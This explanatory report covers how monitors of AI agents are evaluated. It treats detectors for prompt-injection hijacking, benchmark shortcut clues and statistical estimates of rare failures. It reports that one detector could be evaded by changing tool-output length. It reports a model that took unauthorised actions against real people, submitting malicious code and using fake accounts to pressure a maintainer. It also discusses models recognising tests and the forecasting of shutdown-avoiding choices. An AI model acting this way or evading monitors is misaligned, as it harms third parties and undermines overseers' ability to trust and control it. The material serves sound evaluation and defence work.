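In the test set, where half the sessions were hijacked, about 80% of the alerts from the detector with tool counts were correct. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which 15 would be real and 188 false, or 12.2 false alerts for every real one. To make half its alerts correct at that rate, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 19.2% to about 1.6% while still catching as many hijacked sessions. If 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

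The full-text detector looks like the obvious choice, but its score turned out to reflect how the sessions were made.

### Harmless sessions that look like attacks

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the stream. AgentDrift includes look-alikes, which are harmless sessions with legitimate content that resembles an attack. A language model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to check the labels mistook some of them for attacks.

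The detector with tool counts wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of look-alikes. Its precision at a 2% attack rate therefore varies with the mix, although the detector and threshold stay the same:

| Harmless sessions in the stream | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.7% |
| 27% look-alikes, as in the test | 7.6% |
| Look-alikes only | 3.9% |

A company whose staff often ask agents to do unusual things could get three times as many false alerts as one whose agents do the same job every day. A test that contained only ordinary sessions would not show this difference.

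The same detector also flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, in which the agent reads the planted instruction but refuses to follow it. An analyst looking for damage would count these as false alerts, but one looking for the source of an attack would want to see them.

Real alerts can be just as hard to classify. *ADR* (2026) describes a detection system for a company's AI agents. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be true and 49% false. The other 17% correctly detected harmless activity, mostly by the company's security testers. Precision is therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether these count as true alerts. Many of the false alerts came from complicated but legitimate work, such as analysing a large codebase.

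### Why unfamiliar tools reverse the ranking

Companies regularly give agents new tools, so a detector will meet tools that were not in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from the detectors during testing. The detector that used only behaviour was unaffected, but the others got much worse:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all tools known | False alarms, no tools known |
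|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and order of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detector that performed best on familiar tools performed worst on unfamiliar ones. The rankings switched when roughly half of the tool calls used a familiar tool.

The cause is mostly that no training session contained an unknown tool. The neural network represents each tool by a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, and it has one extra list for any unknown tool. Without examples, it never learned useful values for the extra list. It still uses that list when scoring real sessions, which can push a harmless session's score far towards "attack".

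The detector with tool counts has a similar weakness. If it recognises none of the tools, every count is zero, which never happened in training. In tests on a kind of work left out of training, these zeros alone multiplied the detector's estimated odds of an attack by five to seven for every session. This explains the false alarms but not the poorer ranking, because the shift is the same for all sessions. The ranking is worse because the detector must rely on its behaviour measures alone, which it had learned to weigh in combination with the tool counts.

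The researchers filled this gap with dropout, replacing each tool name with the "unknown" marker 20% of the time during training so that the neural network had to learn to do without it. When every tool was unfamiliar, this raised the network's AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were unfamiliar, and it did no worse on familiar tools. The fix is easy to apply, though the detector that used only behaviour still ranked sessions slightly better when every tool was new.

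A threshold can fail even when the detector still ranks most attacks above normal activity. Another detector used a ready-made language encoder to turn each step into numbers, so it could process tool names it hadn't seen before. When the researchers left a whole kind of work out of training, the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.9. But with its old threshold, it caught only 34.5% of attacks in banking, and its false-alarm rate on web tasks was 10.6%, compared with 0.1% in the original test. A company would have to reset such a threshold using its own sessions.

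### Detectors that learn how the test was made

The researchers next tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. None did better than chance, with AUROCs ranging from 0.473 to 0.520. The full-text detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 on AgentDrift to 0.520 on AgentDojo.

The same kinds of detector can learn AgentDojo. When the researchers trained them on some of its tasks and tested them on others, the AUROCs were between 0.741 and 0.996.

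Both benchmarks contain accidental clues. The language model that generated AgentDrift followed different templates for different kinds of session, so the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training sessions but only 5% of hijacked ones. A detector can use the date to recognise ordinary sessions without learning anything about hijacking. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no ordinary ones. The same phrases appear in 95% of failed attacks, so a detector can use them to spot an attack but not to tell whether it worked.

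The behaviour measures relied heavily on the length of the tools' output, which an attacker can influence. Changing that length in hijacked sessions reduced the catch rate of the detector that used tool counts from 77% to 3%.

The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks and definitions of a successful attack, among other things, so the study cannot establish which difference caused the failure. AgentDojo also supplied only 392 harmless sessions. Still, the accidental clues are a good reason to distrust very high scores on either benchmark. More generally, a detector trained on planted exceptions may learn to recognise how they were planted.

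### A language model that judges each action

One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on both benchmarks. It uses a language model to check, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the model is not given the tools' output, which contains the attacker's planted text.

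Abbasi and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, without training the model on either benchmark. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. This score may be somewhat inflated, because Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate the instructions it gives the model. Still, judging whether an action fits the request seems more likely to work in a new setting than looking for particular words or tools.

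With the decision rule that Meta released, the monitor flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would therefore be 9.6%, or about nine false alerts for each true one. The rule makes false alarms more likely in long sessions, because it flags the whole session if the model flags any step. For example, a monitor with an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step would flag 18% of harmless ten-step sessions.

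A better model may help, but how much depends on the sessions. Running the same instructions on Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely changed the AUROC (0.934), but it reduced the false-alarm rate on AgentDojo to 3.8% and raised precision to 32%. On AgentDrift, however, the same setup wrongly flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions and had a precision of only 5.4%.

By the threshold rule, a monitor with 10% precision is still worth using if missing a hijacked session is more than about ten times as bad as reviewing an alert, which seems likely for an agent that can move money. The company could also pass the alerts to a slower second model before a person sees them, as auto mode does with suspicious commands, but this risks dismissing some real attacks.

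### Predicting trouble at an 8% base rate

An alert after the session has ended may come too late to prevent harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict an unethical action from the steps that precede it. In one example, an agent working on university admissions publishes criteria, revises their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step looks legitimate, but together they prepare the way for favouring chosen candidates. The agents have a hidden aim from the start, so the benchmark does not test for hijacking.

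The headline scores are misleading because half of the test cases end badly. A monitor that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision, which gives it an F1 score (a combination of the two) of 0.667. Gemma3-4B averaged 0.667, apparently by flagging nearly everything, and beat GPT-4o, which averaged 0.613.

The researchers therefore also calculated precision at a base rate of 8%. They took this figure from the share of malicious requests in real chatbot conversations, for want of a better estimate. They called a monitor informative if it missed no more than 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags were correct. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both conditions:

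| Model | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 44.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 52.3% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% |

The larger Qwen model without reasoning failed by less than two percentage points, so its failure depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose. Newer models may well pass. The choice of monitor also depends on how much harm a miss would do. Gemma3-27B has the lowest precision of the seven, but it misses less than half as many bad cases as GPT-5.4, which could matter more than its false alarms.

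Reasoning made both Qwen models miss more attacks. In many of these misses, the model judged each step separately or trusted a procedure because it looked official. This may be a sensible way to judge a single action, but it fails when the harm comes from the steps combined.

The 8% rate is probably higher than it would be in practice. If only 2% of cases ended badly, the odds that a flag is correct would be about a quarter of what they are at 8%. Gemma3-27B's precision would fall to roughly 11%, and the larger Qwen model's, without reasoning, to about 66%. The harmless cases in the benchmark are ordinary versions of the same tasks, so a stream with more harmless cases that resemble attacks could produce more false alarms.

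### What an evaluation should report

Abbasi and colleagues recommend fixing the threshold before the test and reporting precision at several stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%. Evaluators should also give the false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless session, so a company can recalculate precision for its own mix of sessions.

The catch rate should also be reported separately for each kind of attack, because an average can hide a kind that the detector nearly always misses. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple classifier that caught 88% of the hijacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end of the session. It caught only 8% of those in which the agent returned to its proper task after one or two bad steps.

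An evaluation should state what share of tool calls used familiar tools and include a test with many new ones, to show how the detector will cope with change. It should also include a simple text-based detector. If that detector scores almost perfectly, the benchmark probably contains accidental clues. When a detector fails on a second benchmark, the evaluators should train the same kind of detector on that benchmark to find out whether the information it uses could have worked at all.

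Researchers who test monitors for hijacked agents need to state whether they are counting flagged tool calls or flagged sessions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that flags tool calls likely to leak information. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls, the probe flagged at least one call in 59% of sessions. That may be acceptable if each flag sends a single call to a reviewer, but not if it halts the agent. At a stricter threshold, set to limit how many sessions it would halt, the probe caught only 26% of the leaking sessions by the time of their first leak.

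## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a normal test

The refund company could check a random sample of requests to measure how often its agent misses exceptions. If one request in 1,000 is an exception, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, though the number could easily be 4 or 17 by chance. If there are ten and the agent misses two, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

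### Intervals for small counts

Those limits come from the exact binomial interval. Anthropic's permission classifier, for example, missed 9 of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, or 17.3%. The lower end of the 95% interval, 8.2%, is the miss rate at which nine or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, 30.3%, is the rate at which nine or fewer would also occur only 2.5% of the time. Wilson's interval, a common approximation, runs from 9.4% to 29.7%.

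Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many exceptions. To measure a miss rate of 17% to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 217 exceptions. If one case in 1,000 is an exception, the tester has to check about 217,000 random cases to find that many.

The interval allows only for chance, not for any bias in how the 52 actions were chosen.

### No failures in n trials

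An agent that misses nothing in a test has a measured miss rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 1%. After ten such trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

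The tester has to be clear about what n counts. Suppose the company checks 10,000 random requests and finds no wrong approvals. By the rule of three, wrong approvals make up less than 0.03% of requests. But exceptions make up only 0.1% of requests, so the agent could still be missing 30% of the exceptions.

The trials also have to be independent. In the experiments on earlier approvals, Gemma-4-E4B missed none of 1,536 exceptions that followed ordinary requests, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.2% for queues of that type. If it caught the same refund scam under 1,536 different customer names, the calculated bound would be the same, but the result would reveal little about how often it misses other scams.

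### Planting exceptions and reweighting the results

A tester can get more exceptions by planting them, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose an agent misses 170 of 1,000 planted exceptions and wrongly flags 40 of 10,000 routine requests. The confidence interval for its miss rate narrows to about 15% to 19%. The tester should keep the two error rates separate and combine them using the rate of exceptions in real work. If that rate is 0.1%, the agent would miss about 17 exceptions in every 100,000 requests and wrongly flag about 400 routine ones.

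The miss rate may also need reweighting, because the mix of planted exceptions can differ from the real mix. Suppose half the planted exceptions involve stolen accounts, of which the agent misses 5%, and half involve goods the customer never bought, of which it misses 40%. The average miss rate in the test is 22.5%. If stolen accounts make up 90% of real exceptions and goods never bought make up the other 10%, the real miss rate is 8.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%). Reweighting cannot account for a kind of exception that nobody planted.

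Another approach is to review real cases but sample suspicious ones more often. Suppose a company's agent has approved 100,000 requests, including 50 exceptions. A random check of 2,000 approvals would find one exception on average. The company instead uses a risk score to identify the 2,000 most suspicious approvals, which contain 40 of the exceptions. It then checks 1,000 approvals chosen at random from this group and 1,000 chosen at random from the other 98,000.

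The first sample should contain about 20 exceptions. Each counts as two, because it had a one-in-two chance of selection, which gives an estimate of 40. The second sample will contain no exceptions about 90% of the time. If it contains one, that exception counts as 98, and the estimate rises from 40 to 138. The estimate is therefore correct on average but usually too low.

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, samples this way every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which selects each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, then divides the item's contribution to the estimate by that probability. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in the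 resulting sample as in one drawn by views alone.

Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 sampled items, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide because a few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated the result. Making the risk score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

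### Whether models recognise a test

An agent might handle a planted exception differently if it recognises it as a test. Suppose it recognises 60% of planted exceptions as tests, and misses 1% of those but 20% of the rest. Its measured miss rate would be 8.6%, although it misses 20% of real exceptions.

Some models can recognise tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude models could tell the test scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to. In a later evaluation, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

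Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

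UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less in these replays and more often said they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A lower attack rate in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of a lower rate in real work. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would help only partly, because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

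Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model concludes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because Mythos 5 also reached that conclusion about real people. Good behaviour is harder to interpret if the model has recognised that it is being tested.

### Searching existing records

A developer can also look for failures that have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It left out some transcripts from sessions with internet access, and one of these contained a fourth.

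Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but four cases are too few to show that it rarely misses one. With no misses in four, the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of 53% on the miss rate. The known incidents may also have influenced what Anthropic searched for, which would make them easier to find than unknown ones.

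### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An ordinary test records only whether each query produced a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each query's probability of failure. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that passes the test may still fail one time in 10,000. Researchers can measure this probability by running the query repeatedly. If the failure is one specific piece of text, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives each word.

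Next, they look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. If p is the failure probability of the riskiest of n queries, the method assumes that

ln(1/p) = K n^(−s)

where K and s are constants. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries fails with probability 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries have halved the exponent. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will fail 1% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 will fail 10% of the time. A developer could therefore see the problem coming after a test in which nothing went wrong.

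The formula comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. To fit it, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then draw a straight line through the points.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. The researchers forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the results with much larger sets. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest. These are the average errors, converted from logarithms to factors:

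| Quantity forecast | Forecasting method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a given failure probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

An error of 50 means the forecast was typically 50 times too high or too low. Even so, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so they are less likely to give false reassurance.

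The chance of at least one failure can be high even when every query is fairly safe. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The researchers also tested the method on harmful choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions, each for a different kind of assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts of how many sets would lead the model to choose the harmful answer were wrong by a factor of 11 on average. But answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what an agent does in real work.

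The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A fraudster who discovers that one kind of refund request works will send more of that kind, and the forecast will then be too low. The method also fits its line to only ten scores, so an unusual test set can change the slope. The experiments forecast at most about three orders of magnitude ahead. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales too, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line over six.

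### Sampling failures more often than they occur

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by sampling from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and correcting for the difference. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and a tester alters it so that each failing output is 10,000 times as likely. The altered agent then fails about 100 times in 1,000 runs. Each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.01 failures in 1,000 runs, or one in 100,000. Testing the original agent would take about ten million runs to produce 100 failures.

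If the altered agent rarely or never produces some kinds of failure, the method's estimate will usually be too low, sometimes by a lot, and the error can't be detected from the results. Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this problem in different ways.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged but uses more computation on answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. The model starts many answers to one prompt. At intervals, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to fail, then copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number. It adjusts the answers' weights to keep each group's total weight the same.

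For example, suppose 96 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and four look worrying. The method runs 50 continuations from each group. The 50 from the worrying group still have a total weight of 4%, so each counts as 0.08%. If ten of them end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.8%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes individual estimates less reliable.

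They first tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, measuring how often the model produced toxic text. For one prompt, direct sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The three best versions of the new method used 14,336 stories per run, and their average estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.29 in 100,000. These averages differ from the direct estimate by 1% to 4%, but the direct sample contained only 13 toxic stories. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, which is too wide to confirm that the new method is that accurate.

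Single runs were also unreliable, with a standard deviation of at least 2 in 100,000, larger than the rate. The best version was about as accurate as direct sampling with twice as many stories. A version that grouped unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were did worse than direct sampling.

The researchers then tried harmful requests on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers per run. The last column here is the standard deviation to expect from direct sampling with the same number of answers:

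| Type of request | Failure rate in 10,000 direct samples | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Expected for direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

The method's estimates varied less than those from direct sampling only for the rarest failure, and even that comparison is uncertain because there were five runs per request. An advantage limited to the rarest failure fits the method's purpose, since direct sampling already works reasonably well for a failure that occurs 3% of the time.

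The clearest advantage of weighted ensemble sampling is that testers can reuse the results if they change the definition of a failure. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt, the true failure rate rose more than sixfold. Two importance-sampling methods built for the old definition underestimated the new rate by about 60%. The versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used the model's internal activity were within about 2% of it.

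### Splitting a rare event into common steps

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study much rarer events, which occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They estimate how often a model will output a particular next word when given random text.

The method searches the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes just before choosing a word. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how close the model is to choosing the target word. It sets a cutoff that the top 40% pass, copies those activations to restore the number to 2,000, and shifts the copies at random, rejecting any shift that takes the score below the cutoff. Then it repeats the process with a higher cutoff. The estimated probability that the model chooses the target word is the product of the shares that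 passed each cutoff. Because these shares multiply, about 23 rounds at 40% reach one in a billion without any single round having to measure a rare event.

The researchers compared the estimates with direct samples of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs on three small models with one, two and four layers. Importance sampling over input text often found no failures, so it gave an estimate of zero. A faster method that also uses activations tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied widely from word to word, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and type of input.

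Running the method again would not expose these errors, because repeated runs for the same word usually gave similar estimates. The main cause seems to be the assumption about how often extreme activations occur. On the hardest type of input, the usual setting underestimated the probability of 1 of the 12 target words by a factor of at least 1,000. Assuming a bell curve instead raised this to 11 of the 12.

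The best method also depends on whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. The faster method did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, because it usually overestimated. It also took less than 1% of the time the other method needed. A developer who wants a cautious upper estimate might reasonably prefer it.

The search may find activations that no text could produce. The experiments also covered only one word at a time, whereas an agent that pays a fraudulent refund makes a series of choices over a whole session. For now, a varied set of planted exceptions is probably more useful to the refund company than either sampling method.

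### When the labeller makes mistakes

All these estimates depend on someone recognising a failure. Suppose a labeller checks a stream with base rate π, catching a share r of exceptions and wrongly flagging a share f of routine cases. The measured base rate is

m = rπ + f(1 − π)

When exceptions are rare, false alarms distort this figure far more than misses do. Here the true base rate is always 0.1%:

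| Labeller's catch rate | Labeller's false-alarm rate | Measured base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.09% |

If about 1 in 1,000 cases is an exception, wrongly flagging 1% of routine cases makes the measured rate almost 11 times the true rate, whereas missing half of the exceptions only halves it. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's language-model labeller mainly to avoid false alarms, while keeping its catch rate above a minimum.

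If the labeller's error rates are known, the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true base rate by solving the equation for π:

π = (m − f) / (r − f)

With a measured rate of 0.19%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 90%, the corrected rate is 0.09/89.9, or 0.1%.

This correction requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. Suppose a specialist rechecks 1,000 routine cases and finds that the labeller wrongly flagged one. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is then 0.0025% to 0.56%. At the upper end, the corrected base rate is negative, which is impossible. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, the specialist would need to recheck about 96,000 routine cases.

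Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They also recommend estimating the labeller's error rates on cases drawn with the same sampling probabilities as the main sample. Otherwise, if the labeller does worse on risky or popular content, the correction will use the wrong rates.

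A company that labels its whole stream may find it easier to have a specialist recheck every flag. Among 100,000 requests, the labeller in the example would flag 190, and the specialist would find that 90 were real. Dividing those 90 by the labeller's 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 100 exceptions. If the true catch rate were 80%, there would be about 113. An error in the catch rate therefore matters much less here than a small error in the false-alarm rate does in the Rogan-Gladen correction.
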